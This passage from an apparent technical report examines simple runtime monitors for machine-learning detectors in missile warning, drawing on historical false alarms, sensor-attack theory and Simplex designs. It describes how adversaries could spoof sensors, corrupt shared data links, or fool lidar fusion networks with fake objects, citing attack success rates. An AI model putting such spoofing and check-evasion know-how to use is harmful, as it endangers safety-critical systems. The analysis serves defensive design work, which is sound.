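where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The honest sensors must therefore always outnumber the corrupted ones. For sensors that all measure the same quantity without noise, the limits are:

| Number of sensors | Corrupted sensors the system can correct for | Corrupted sensors the system can detect |
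|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |

The row for two sensors matters most for dual phenomenology. If infrared and radar disagree, a monitor can detect that something is wrong, but the comparison alone cannot show which sensor to trust. This supports passing the disagreement to people instead of letting software choose between them.

### How far the theorems apply to warning

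Missile warning meets few of the conditions these theorems assume. Both sets of theorems assume a linear system, in which effects add together, and a known mathematical model. Fawzi and colleagues also leave out noise and assume that the adversary controls the same sensors throughout. Pasqualetti and colleagues assume an adversary who knows everything about the system, including its exact state.

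The central impossibility result still applies, because it depends only on a monitor giving identical answers to identical data. It is more troubling for missile warning than for a factory. An adversary who damages a factory tries to make the data resemble normal operation, as Stuxnet did, whereas one who fakes a missile attack tries to make the data resemble a real attack. A monitor that rejected those data would also reject a real attack that produced them, so engineers could remove the false alarm only by accepting that the monitor would miss the real attack.

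The limit on corrupted sensors is harder to apply here. A false heat source on the ground would affect every infrared satellite that could view it, so ten satellites would not provide ten independent votes. Designers should instead count the kinds of physical signal the sensors measure. Infrared and radar provide only two votes, so the system cannot correct for even one false vote.

Waiting for more data also helps only up to a point. In Fawzi and colleagues' model, the number of corrupted sensors that a system can correct for stops rising once there are as many rounds of measurements as values in the state. An object with a position and velocity in three dimensions has six values, so six rounds would be enough to reach that limit. Because real data are noisy, further measurements would improve accuracy, but they would not make a consistent fake inconsistent. Waiting is much more useful if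 it adds data from a new source, such as a radar.

Some of the more hopeful results do not apply to missile warning. Fawzi and colleagues show that engineers can make a system more resistant to attack by changing how it is controlled, but a warning system cannot steer the missiles it observes. Monitors that detect every detectable attack need an accurate model of the whole system. Physics models a missile coasting through space well, but it cannot model when a government will launch one.

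A simple monitor may recognise some spoofed attacks because real adversaries don't know everything and may make mistakes that it can find. Fawzi and colleagues also point out that prior knowledge can rule out some states. For example, a track that begins where no launcher could be is suspect even if the sensors agree.

### Dual phenomenology as a monitor

Dual phenomenology compares two sources that are hard to falsify in the same way. The illustrative one-in-a-million rate of joint false alarms came from multiplying the chances of independent faults, so it does not apply to an adversary who deliberately falsifies both. The relevant question is how much the adversary would have to do, and that depends on the rule for combining the sensors:

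| Rule | To cause a false alarm | To cause a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Veto: both must report an attack | Falsify both | Silence either one |
| Backstop: either may issue a warning | Falsify either one | Silence both |
| Flag: people learn of a disagreement | Falsify both, or falsify one and hope people believe it | Silence both, or silence one and hope people dismiss the other |

A veto rule therefore makes it harder to create a false alarm but easier to hide an attack. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a 2018 War on the Rocks article by Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, describes a similar problem in the American system for detecting nuclear explosions. If ground software requires several sensors to agree, raising the required number makes a report less likely. Insiders call this "the silent sensor syndrome".

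Fooling both the infrared satellites and the radars from outside the system would be very hard. An adversary would need a heat source that brightened, moved and faded like a rocket plume from the viewpoint of every satellite covering the area. Minutes later, radars would have to detect objects at the positions and speeds implied by the infrared data, and those objects would have to continue along ballistic paths. Faking a large attack would require doing this for many missiles at once. Each extra satellite or radar adds more measurements that must agree, even if it detects the same physical phenomenon as existing sensors.

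An attacker would probably find it easier to falsify the data after they leave the sensors, at a point where both streams pass through the same software or communications link. The difference in physics between the sensors offers no protection there. Any component that both streams share on the way to the people who compare them therefore limits the independence that dual phenomenology can provide.

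The check also cannot show whether a missile is nuclear. A real missile with a conventional warhead, or with none, would pass both the infrared and radar tests, and both sensors would be correct. Nuño and Standley argue that only a nuclear explosion makes an attack unambiguously nuclear. They describe combining infrared data with detonation sensors, which rely on different physics from both infrared and radar. This confirmation is strong, but it comes after the first weapon has exploded. The check is weaker still for cruise missiles and bombers. Richter and Tom note that these give off much less heat than ballistic missiles and do not follow predictable ballistic paths, so a monitor has neither a clear infrared signal nor a simple law of flight to use.

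Even a spoof that the monitor catches could do harm. Nuño and Standley warn that operators may hesitate to declare an emergency if an enemy has secretly caused earlier false alarms. An adversary could therefore falsify one sensor repeatedly to teach operators to ignore disagreements before a real attack. A flag rule is particularly vulnerable because it depends on people taking flags seriously.

### Why combining data too early weakens the check

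Sensor fusion, which merges data from several sensors into one result, can remove the disagreement that a monitor needs to detect. Suppose fusion software starts from even odds and multiplies in the evidence from each sensor. If infrared favours a missile by 50 to 1 and radar favours one by 20 to 1, the combined odds are 1,000 to 1, a probability of 99.9 per cent. If infrared favours a missile by 100,000 to 1 but radar counts against one by 100 to 1, the combined odds are the same, even though the sensors disagree. An adversary who can falsify the infrared data might therefore make them convincing enough to outweigh the radar.

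A learned component might also come to ignore one of its sources. Sun and colleagues tested two networks that combined different views of the same lidar data, including a front view that shows which objects block others. Combining the views did not make either network more resistant to fake cars, because the other view dominated the networks' decisions. A new design that made the network analyse the front view first cut the attacks' average success rate to 2.3 per cent. But when Hallyburton and colleagues tested that design against fakes that fitted their surroundings, 90.3 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

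A missile warning network could develop the same tendency. If infrared data were nearly always sufficient in training, the network might learn to give radar little weight. Its designers could still describe it as using both sensors, but an adversary would need to fool only the infrared one. Testing the network with each sensor's data removed or falsified in turn would help reveal this.

Fusion has advantages, as its success against crude fakes shows. Keeping the assessments separate does not expose every fake either. Baidu's Apollo driving software analyses camera and lidar data separately before combining the results, and in simulation it still braked for a fake car that was consistent with both. Separate assessments preserve evidence of a contradiction between sensors, but there is no contradiction if the false data fit both.

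The practical solution is to let the learned component fuse the data while a monitor compares separate infrared and radar assessments made before fusion. Richter and Tom suggest looking for separate algorithms for each type of sensor as a sign that a country has kept dual phenomenology. The monitor's inputs must also bypass any learned software that prepares data for the fusion network, for the same reason that *Synergistic Simplex* prohibits upstream outputs. For a system such as FORGE, this means showing each sensor's original assessment beside the combined score.

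## How have simple checks performed in warning systems in service?

In every published nuclear false alarm, a person worked out that no attack was under way, usually by comparing a display with another data source. Automatic checks came later and dealt with narrower faults.

### Routine filtering at NORAD

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, describes three levels of conference call that American command posts use to evaluate doubtful detections. Duty officers hold a *missile display conference* to evaluate what the sensors have picked up. If NORAD's commander thinks there may be a threat, a *threat assessment conference* brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A *missile attack conference* brings in the president, but nobody had called one as of October 1980.

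Hayes reproduces NORAD's yearly counts for the first two levels:

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences to evaluate a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

There were about seven routine conferences a day, mostly about natural heat sources, harmless launches and changes to the sensors. Another 999 conferences dealt with possible threats, and only six events went on to a threat assessment. People with access to several kinds of data can evidently dismiss many harmless detections without alarming anyone senior.

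It is less clear that the filtering improved. Conferences about possible threats rose sixfold while threat assessments fell to zero, but more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests or a change in the criteria for calling a conference could each explain part of that. In 1985 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, testified that false events had not stopped (*Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*).

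Public documents give the cause of five of the six threat assessments. Two involved real objects. In October 1979 a radar detected a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a missile launched from a submarine. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) recounts how William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, got a call about it and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise. Odom reported the next day that the possible impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (*Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, 1980).

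The other three began in computers, even though NORAD's spokesmen thought that computers and communications equipment sent out false information only two or three times a year, while the sensors picked up something harmless several times a day. A given computer fault was therefore far more likely than a natural event to get past the first level. One likely reason is that a computer fault can make a screen show many missiles, while a natural heat source tends to look ambiguous.

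### What exposed each false alarm

| Date | Where the false data entered | What exposed them | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June 1978 | The computer of a radar that sees missiles late in flight | NORAD found the computer error | 7 minutes |
| 9 November 1979 | NORAD's warning computers | Satellites and radars showed no missiles | First doubts within 1 minute, official assessment in about 6 to 8 |
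| 5 and 6 March 1980 | A radar's computer, then a satellite ground station | Staff knew that tests were under way | Almost at once |
| 3 June 1980 | Messages leaving NORAD | Sensors showed nothing, and the displays were erratic | Minutes |
| 26 September 1983 | A Soviet infrared satellite | An officer found the attack implausible | Minutes |

People made all of these checks, though some were simple enough for software. In the 1978 case, the radar was one of the last sensors in the warning sequence, so satellites and other radars should have reported an attack first. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, wrote that this made an attack very unlikely from the beginning. A few lines of code could enforce this order, but they would also reject a true report if the earlier sensors had failed or an enemy had destroyed them.

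### Exercise data in November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's live warning displays showed a simulated Soviet attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The simulated attack also appeared automatically at other command posts, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded a detailed explanation from the defence secretary, Harold Brown, to the White House.

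Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's command centre received some warning data directly from the sensors, without NORAD's processing. This was a better source than the display. Within 60 seconds, officials at both places noticed discrepancies that a real mass attack could not have produced. The infrared satellites and the radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no missiles. NORAD's own staff began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute.

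Brown wrote that the threat assessment conference reached the right answer in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that there was no attack. The two figures may have different start or end points. Either delay would use up much of the time available in an attack by submarines close to the coast.

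A monitor that checked only whether the attack was plausible would probably have failed. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display showed what operators expected of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. Exercise designers had good reason to give the simulated missiles physically realistic flight paths. People found the discrepancy only when they compared the processed picture with data from an earlier stage. They could do this because of direct links that existed before anyone knew what kind of error they would be needed to detect.

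The check did not prevent every reaction. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Accounts conflict on whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told the president that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown was writing within two weeks of the event and had access to the records, though he had a reason to be reassuring.

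The cause of the failure is uncertain, although newspapers blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Because NORAD could not identify a fault to repair, it had to keep test data away from the live system altogether, and it built a separate test centre for $16 million.

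Before that centre opened, test data passed as real twice more. On 5 March 1980 a computer at a new radar site, not yet in service, matched a simulated target to a real one. The next day a mix-up over a switch at a satellite ground station in Australia sent out test data as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that no forces reacted either time. A general was monitoring both tests, and everyone involved in the second had received 72 hours' notice. Advance notice is an easy and effective check, but it works only when the false data comes from a planned test.

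### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC still sent its alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

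Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The posts decided this because the sensors had detected nothing, the reported launches followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing quite different attacks.

The fault was in the equipment that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD tested the lines by continuously sending messages in the format it would use for a real attack, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip failed and replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. The analysis computers were working properly, and NORAD had no display of the outgoing messages, so its staff could not see the errors.

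On 6 June, NORAD tried to find the fault by running the system in the same configuration to see whether the error would recur. It did, causing another alarm, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'* reported that each alert lasted three minutes before other sources showed it to be false. Official accounts differ on how far the second alert escalated. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists it as a threat assessment conference, while the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, puts it below that level. NORAD's yearly counts match the White House account.

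After the June alarms, NORAD added several checks of the kind a runtime monitor might perform:

- **Message tracing.** New software followed each message through its preparation and checked that the message going out matched the one that went in.
- **Checksums.** Each message carried a checksum, which would almost certainly reveal a zero that had become a 2 on the way.
- **A harmless test message.** Line tests no longer used the attack format, so a corrupted test would not have a field for the number of missiles.
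- **An alarm on real warnings.** Equipment on the outgoing lines alerted NORAD's staff whenever an attack message went out, and a new display showed them its contents.

These checks, like the software that deletes duplicate warnings, work without establishing whether missiles are in flight. Message tracing is needed alongside the checksums, because a message that a chip corrupts before the sender calculates its checksum will still match that checksum.

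Software that guaranteed faithful transmission would not have prevented the November alarm, because the false attack was already in NORAD's computers. People still had to look at the sensors to catch that kind of error. SAC's duty officer previously had orders to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any sign of an attack. Under the new orders, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data first, under most conditions.

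A check can also set off the reaction it is supposed to prevent. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Standing procedures required the Pacific command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off when such a conference was called. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack.

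It is uncertain how close any of this came to reaching the president. According to Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defence secretary, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report an attack, then rang back to say it involved 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980, which better fits the reported time of three in the morning. If Gates's account is right, people compared the sources just in time.

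Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in an argument summarised by the National Security Archive, cautioned that officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarms had come during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. These views are compatible, since the checks did work, but under fairly favourable conditions.

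### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a newly installed Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The usual explanation is that a satellite detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds and the system registered it as the heat of rocket engines. The false data therefore entered at the sensor, so comparing the display with less processed satellite data, as the Americans had done in 1979, might not have shown whether the alarm was false.

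The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had no radar confirmation and could not wait for it. IPS recounts that he judged the alarm false and refused to report it as an attack. He later said that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system.

Petrov was right, but his main reason, the small number of missiles, would make a dangerous rule for a monitor. Software that rejected any warning of fewer than, say, 20 missiles would have caught this false alarm, but it would also suppress a warning of a real but limited strike. An adversary who knew the rule could stay below the threshold. A simple monitor would apply the rule every time, without weighing the number against other information as Petrov could that night. His judgement also depended on his temperament and training, so it gives little reason to expect the next officer to do the same.

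### False warnings from certified aircraft systems

Airliners carry certified warning systems without machine learning, so they show what false input can do even when the software is sound. One of these systems warns pilots about terrain. Like the F-16's ground-collision system, it uses a stored map, but it leaves the response to the pilots. It usually gets the aircraft's position from satellite navigation.

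Military units in and around several conflict zones now transmit false navigation signals, largely to confuse drones and missiles, and passing airliners receive them too. In September 2024 OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other flight-operations staff, reported that such spoofing was affecting about 1,500 flights a day, up from about 300 at the start of the year. Some crews heard a "pull up" warning while cruising far above any mountain. False warnings could also occur long after an aircraft had left the affected area, because its equipment had not recovered.

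The terrain software worked as specified. It received a position and height, found them dangerously close to the ground, and issued a warning. Proving the code correct would not have prevented this false warning.

Pilots can often recognise the error from other instruments. A radio altimeter, for example, measures height above the ground directly below by bouncing radio waves off it, so a false navigation signal doesn't affect it. It is only a partial substitute because it can't detect a mountain ahead. A terrain warning leaves little time to think, and pilots normally train to climb at once. OPSGROUP was concerned that repeated false warnings would teach them to hesitate. Switching off the map-based warnings in affected areas stops the false alarms but also removes the protection against real terrain.

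Airliners carry a different system, which sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, works out their distance from the time the replies take, and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems likely. On the morning of 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport received alerts about aircraft that were not there. Some broke off their landings, which was reasonable, especially as an airliner and an army helicopter had collided near the airport in January, killing 67 people.

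At a Senate hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment. He said they had used a radio band that the collision-avoidance system also uses, despite an earlier warning from the Federal Aviation Administration. His account identifies a probable source but doesn't explain exactly how the interference produced convincing false aircraft, and nobody seems to have intended to deceive the airliners.

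Controllers' radar and the pilots' own view could contradict these alerts, but the crews who followed their training acted before anyone had checked the alerts against either source. Acting before checking is usually right in an airliner but would be disastrous in nuclear retaliation.

### What this record cannot show

All the nuclear alarms were false, so a check that rejected every alarm would have been right every time. The published cases therefore give some evidence of how well people recognise false attacks, but almost none of how often the same checks would make them dismiss a real one. Hart and Goldwater raised a version of this problem when they asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of erroneous data.

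In the best-known case of a true warning, a simple equipment check gave the right answer, but a person with more context overruled it. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two radar operators in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft 137 miles away. They tested their equipment, found no fault and reported the detection, but headquarters told them that the aircraft were friendly bombers. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. The War on the Rocks article on surprise attack, which retells the story, argues that officers who think an attack very unlikely will look for harmless explanations.

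None of the known nuclear cases was an adversary's deception either, so they offer less reassurance about how simple checks would perform against one. In June 1980 the false launches were random and differed between command posts. An adversary who could alter the messages would presumably show every command post the same well-planned attack, which would remove two of the three signs that revealed the error. The third sign, the absence of launches in the sensor data, would remain unless the adversary could falsify that data too. The navigation spoofing that affects airliners is deliberate, but its targets are mostly weapons and drones, so it doesn't show what someone could achieve by designing signals to defeat a particular warning system.

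Secrecy keeps some successes and failures of these checks out of the public record. When a check stops a false report, nobody has a reason to publish it, and governments may also hide failures. NORAD kept no records of false computer messages before June 1980, so its estimate of two or three a year relied on memory. The public did not learn of another American false alert, on 28 May 1980, until the National Security Archive published documents in 2012, and the details of the alert were still classified then. Even less information is public about current systems, since Hayes found no public equivalent of NORAD's old conference counts.

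## Does the fallback give back only what machine learning was added to exceed?

The Space Force wants learned detectors because simpler software misses some missiles and reports many false tracks. But if a simple detector must approve every warning, the system can report only launches that the simple detector would have reported by itself, so the learned component seems to have no purpose.

The objection is weaker for control systems such as cars, where safety and performance are different things. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes a typical fallback as a controller that simply halts the machine. A halted car performs badly, but it rarely has to halt, and the learned component gives a faster or smoother ride the rest of the time. Even for control systems, *Synergistic Simplex* calls the limited performance of monitors "a major bottleneck". In a warning system,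 the learned component improves launch detection and the monitor has to check that same task, so the monitor's limits apply to every launch, not only to emergencies.

### An invented example

Of 100 launches, 80 are bright and 20 are faint. A simple detector catches all the bright ones and none of the faint ones. A learned detector catches 79 of the bright ones and 18 of the faint ones.

| | Bright launches detected | Faint launches detected | Total |
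|---|---|---|---|
| Simple detector alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Learned detector alone | 79 | 18 | 97 |
| Veto rule (both must agree) | 79 | 0 | 79 |
| Backstop rule (either may warn) | 80 | 18 | 98 |

The veto rule does worse than the simple detector alone. The launches that both detectors report are always a subset of those that the simple one reports, so under a veto rule the learned component can lose detections but never add any. It can only help by reducing false alarms.

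The backstop rule detects 98 launches, but the verified detector finds only the 80 bright ones. Alerts for the 18 faint ones, and any false alarms the learned detector adds, depend on the learned detector alone. The verified detector adds one launch to those the learned detector finds by itself.

Under a flag rule, the detectors both catch 79 launches, disagree on 19 and both miss 2. Eighteen of the 19 disagreements involve faint launches, so operators would mainly have to judge cases that simple software cannot help them with.

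The gap grows as the share of faint launches rises. If half were faint and the detectors performed as before, the learned detector would catch about 94 of 100 launches and the veto rule about 49.

### Targets that strain simple detectors

According to the Pentagon's September 2026 request for AI software, quoted by Peck, existing tools have trouble distinguishing closely spaced objects, tracking new kinds of threat and keeping their models of threats up to date. Several kinds of weapon cause these problems, for different reasons.

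A hypersonic glide vehicle rides a rocket to high speed and then glides through the upper atmosphere, where it can turn. *Hypersonic Weapons-Part 1* (Wright and Tracy, 2023) describes a test programme in which an American glider was meant to cover about 60 per cent of a 7,600-kilometre flight below an altitude of 50 kilometres. A manoeuvring warhead from a long-range ballistic missile would spend well under 10 per cent of its flight that low. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025) explains that most ground radars cannot detect a glider until late in its flight, because the Earth's curve hides it. It also quotes Mike Griffin, a former Pentagon official, describing hypersonic targets as "10 to 20 times dimmer" than what American satellites in high orbit normally track.

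A rule written for ballistic flight could reject a glider. By Wright and Tracy's figures, a glider travelling at 4.5 kilometres a second typically flies at a height of about 43 kilometres. An object moving horizontally at that height and speed without lift would fall nearly 12 kilometres in the next minute, even allowing for the curve of the Earth, while the glider stays roughly level. A monitor that allowed a deviation of up to 1 kilometre from the ballistic path would reject the glider as physically impossible in less than 20 seconds.

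Rules for deciding who is in danger have a similar problem. Software can calculate where a ballistic warhead will land, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a glider's intended target is harder to predict. A rule that dismissed any object not heading for North America might dismiss a glider that had not yet turned toward it.

Cruise missiles fly low under their own power, and they are hard to detect mostly because the Earth's curvature hides them from radar near the ground. CSIS (2021), a Washington think tank, calculates that a sensor 10 feet above the ground can detect a target flying at 300 feet only within about 25 nautical miles. A missile flying at 500 knots covers that distance in three minutes. Neither machine learning nor simpler software can find an object that the radar beam doesn't reach. Raising the sensor to 10,000 feet helps far more, extending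 the range to about 144 nautical miles by the usual formula for radar range over a curved Earth.

Some missiles have small engines that give off little heat. According to Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, as Hayes quotes it, staff rate satellite coverage of some regions by the dimmest theater missile that the satellites can detect there, and the satellite system recalculates this limit automatically. A learned detector might find a missile just below the limit, because the satellites record its heat, but not clearly enough for a simple threshold to detect it.

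A fractional orbital bombardment system puts a warhead into orbit and brings it down before it completes a full circle. Wright and Fetter (2026), in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, calculate that early warning radars would see a warhead orbiting at 120 kilometres from perhaps 1,000 kilometres away, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for an ordinary long-range missile. A rule that looked for a ballistic path ending on the ground would miss the warhead while it was in orbit, because its path wouldn't meet the ground until its rocket fired again.

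A disguised launch would be harder still. Wright and Fetter explain that analysts recognise a satellite launch by its location, its type of rocket, how it climbs and the advance warning to air traffic. These rules are sensible, given that the United States, China and Russia made 303 space launches in 2025. But an attacker could copy an earlier satellite launch in all these respects. By their calculations, the warhead could then reach the ground as little as 1.5 minutes after its rocket fired from an orbit at 120 kilometres, or 3 minutes from one at 400 kilometres. They think a country would consider such an attack only in the most desperate circumstances, because it would be so risky.

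None of this shows that machine learning is the only remedy. Wright and Tracy report that their earlier modelling found that many common claims about gliders' speed, manoeuvrability and detectability were exaggerated or false. Published calculations suggest that a glider's heat could be too faint for the old Defense Support Program satellites to detect but still detectable by the SBIRS satellites that have replaced them. In March 2025, the US Navy and the Missile Defense Agency used data from a more sensitive satellite sensor to track a manoeuvring hypersonic target, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Why Hypersonic Missiles' Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, suggests that future sensors might also look for unusual wavelengths of light from chemical reactions around a glider.

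A better sensor also raises the simple detector's limit. If a new satellite let the simple detector catch 15 of the 20 faint launches in the example, the learned detector would have much less to add and the objection would matter less.

### Checking only what every missile must do

Without being a detector itself, the monitor can check conditions that hold for any real missile, however faint: the sensor has passed its self-test, the object has not jumped across the image faster than any rocket could fly, and the raw data contain heat at the reported position. If all 100 launches in the example meet these conditions, the monitor's veto removes none of the 97 that the learned detector finds.

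The monitor is a weaker defence against false alarms, however, because a sunlit cloud also moves smoothly and appears in the raw data. If 30 per cent of the learned detector's false alarms break one of the rules, the monitor removes only that 30 per cent. An independent simple detector with a veto might remove 99 per cent, but it would also reject the faint launches.

Engineers also have to be right about what every missile must do. They could once reasonably expect a long-range warhead to fly ballistically above the atmosphere, but gliders made that a bad rule. They could replace it with a looser one, such as a limit on how sharply an object can turn, but that would let through more false tracks. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of such monitors, treats how to derive a monitor's requirements from the safety objectives as a separate design question.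 For missile warning, engineers would have to revisit that question whenever a country tested a new weapon.

Wrongful rejections also accumulate as conditions are added. Ten rules that each wrongly reject 1 per cent of real launches would together reject almost 10 per cent, if their errors were independent. Dario and colleagues found a similar effect when they combined monitors for a neural network that locates runways. Each new monitor reduced the share of images for which the system gave an answer, although the safety gains from different kinds of monitor were nearly additive.

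### Checking a track that a learned component has found

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with sorting. Computer scientists use this in certifying algorithms, which output a certificate along with each answer. A separate, much simpler program uses the certificate to confirm that the answer is right.

For example, the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462 is 21. A certifying program would output 21 together with the numbers −3 and 7. The checker confirms that 21 divides both numbers, and then that

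−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the left side of this equation, and therefore 21, so no common divisor can be larger. The checker needs only a few lines of arithmetic. The proof holds whether the answer came from a textbook method or a neural network.

A missile track could serve as a certificate of this kind. Suppose a dim missile adds 1.5 units of brightness to one pixel in each satellite image, while random noise in a pixel typically varies by 1 unit. A simple detector that reports any pixel above 5 units will almost never catch it. But if a learned component proposes the missile's path across 36 images, a simple program can add up the brightness along that path. The signal grows with the number of images n, while the noise grows only with its square root:

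total signal ÷ total noise = 1.5n ÷ √n = 1.5 × √36 = 9

A signal nine times the noise is easy to recognise, but the simple program could not have found the path so easily by itself. A million starting pixels and 10,000 combinations of speed and direction give 10 billion possible paths, even if all of them are straight. Conventional software can search them, but doing so takes a lot of computation.

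The checker's threshold must also account for the number of paths searched. Among 10 billion paths of pure noise, about ten will exceed six times the typical noise by chance, and a learned component that searches for promising paths may well select one of them. With a threshold of eight times the typical noise and a new search every minute, noise alone would produce a false track about once every four months, and the dim missile would pass 84 per cent of the time. Using 49 images instead of 36 would raise that to more than 99 per cent, but the system would have to wait a third longer.

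In the 100-launch example, the checker would confirm all 79 bright launches that the learned detector found and, after 36 images, about 15 of the 18 faint ones. If the simple detector could also issue warnings by itself, the system would detect about 95 launches, and a verified program would have tested the evidence for every warning. This is well above the 80 that the simple detector finds alone, so the objection fails in this example.

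Three drawbacks remain. First, the check takes time, and it takes longer for a dim missile. Second, it establishes only that something warm moved along a path, so an aircraft or the edge of a cloud might pass. Third, a certificate can only support a report that a missile is present. If the learned component proposes no track, there is nothing to check, and proving that an image contains no missile would require the full search that the design was meant to avoid.

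*Synergistic Simplex* also uses a verified program to check what the learned component proposes, but its proof of safety requires only that the check never approves an unsafe action. The check may reject any number of safe actions, because the car can then brake. In a warning system, wrongly rejecting a track means missing a launch, so the check must reliably avoid wrong rejections as well as wrong approvals. *Synergistic Simplex* also lets the learned component try again after a rejection. In a warning system, this would give noise another chance to pass, and engineers would have to allow for that when setting the threshold.

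### Keeping to speed and sorting

Designers could instead avoid the conflict by giving the learned component no role in deciding whether a warning goes out. It could help operators work faster or put the detections most likely to be missiles at the top of their list.

In Wright and Fetter's timeline, satellites detect a rocket's plume about one minute after launch. Over the next three minutes, staff work out the launch site, the type of rocket and how it is climbing, then report how confident they are that it is a threat. Faster analysis could therefore save at most about three minutes. That would be useful against an ordinary intercontinental missile, which may leave the president 20 minutes, and much more useful against a warhead on a low orbit, which might leave only 10. But software cannot bring forward the radar confirmation, which comes about 10 minutes after launch for the ordinary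 missile and 15 for the orbital one.

Sorting has the advantage that a simple verified program can check what matters most, which is that every track that entered the list is still on it. A sorting error can therefore delay the operator's review of a track, but it can't delete the track. Suppose 60 tracks arrive at once and an operator needs 10 seconds for each. In random order, a real missile waits about five minutes on average. If the learned component puts it among the first three, the operator reaches it within half a minute. If the learned component puts it last, the operator still reaches it within 10 minutes.

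That protection fails if tracks arrive faster than operators can clear them, because operators never review a track that stays at the bottom. A fixed rule could prevent this by moving any track to the top after a certain wait.

Sorting by type is riskier than sorting by urgency. Strategic Command's instruction treats "event mistyping", such as reporting a theater missile under the wrong warning category, as a reporting error. Hayes quotes the instruction's explanation that correct typing matters because it prompts actions at the operational and strategic levels. If a learned component assigned the type, its mistakes could set off the wrong response even if it could not issue or suppress a warning.

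This approach gives up the extra detections. In the example, the system would still catch 80 launches, but the 20 faint ones would never reach the list. The approach is better suited to a service whose main problem is too many tracks than to one that is missing missiles. Space Force personnel have described their main problem as too many tracks.

### When a better learned component makes the monitor less useful

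The comparison so far assumes the learned component stays the same. But developers often retrain such components, and a monitor that helped one version may help the next one less. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this with a simulated self-driving car.

Terrosi and colleagues studied a car driven by a neural network. A monitor without machine learning used lidar to measure the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and braked if a crash seemed likely. The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training and tested each version in the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations.

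They first ran every trip without the monitor and recorded the network's actions. Then they replayed each trip with the monitor, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. This prevented an earlier false alarm from slowing the car and changing what happened next. They called the share of crashes that the monitor prevented its *coverage*. The rate of crashes for the whole car is then

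crashes with the monitor = crashes without it × (1 − coverage)

The second and fifth versions of the network show the effect most clearly:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles | 0.50, then 0.29 | 76%, then 57% | 0.120, then 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48, then 0.32 | 73%, then 54% | 0.130, then 0.147 |
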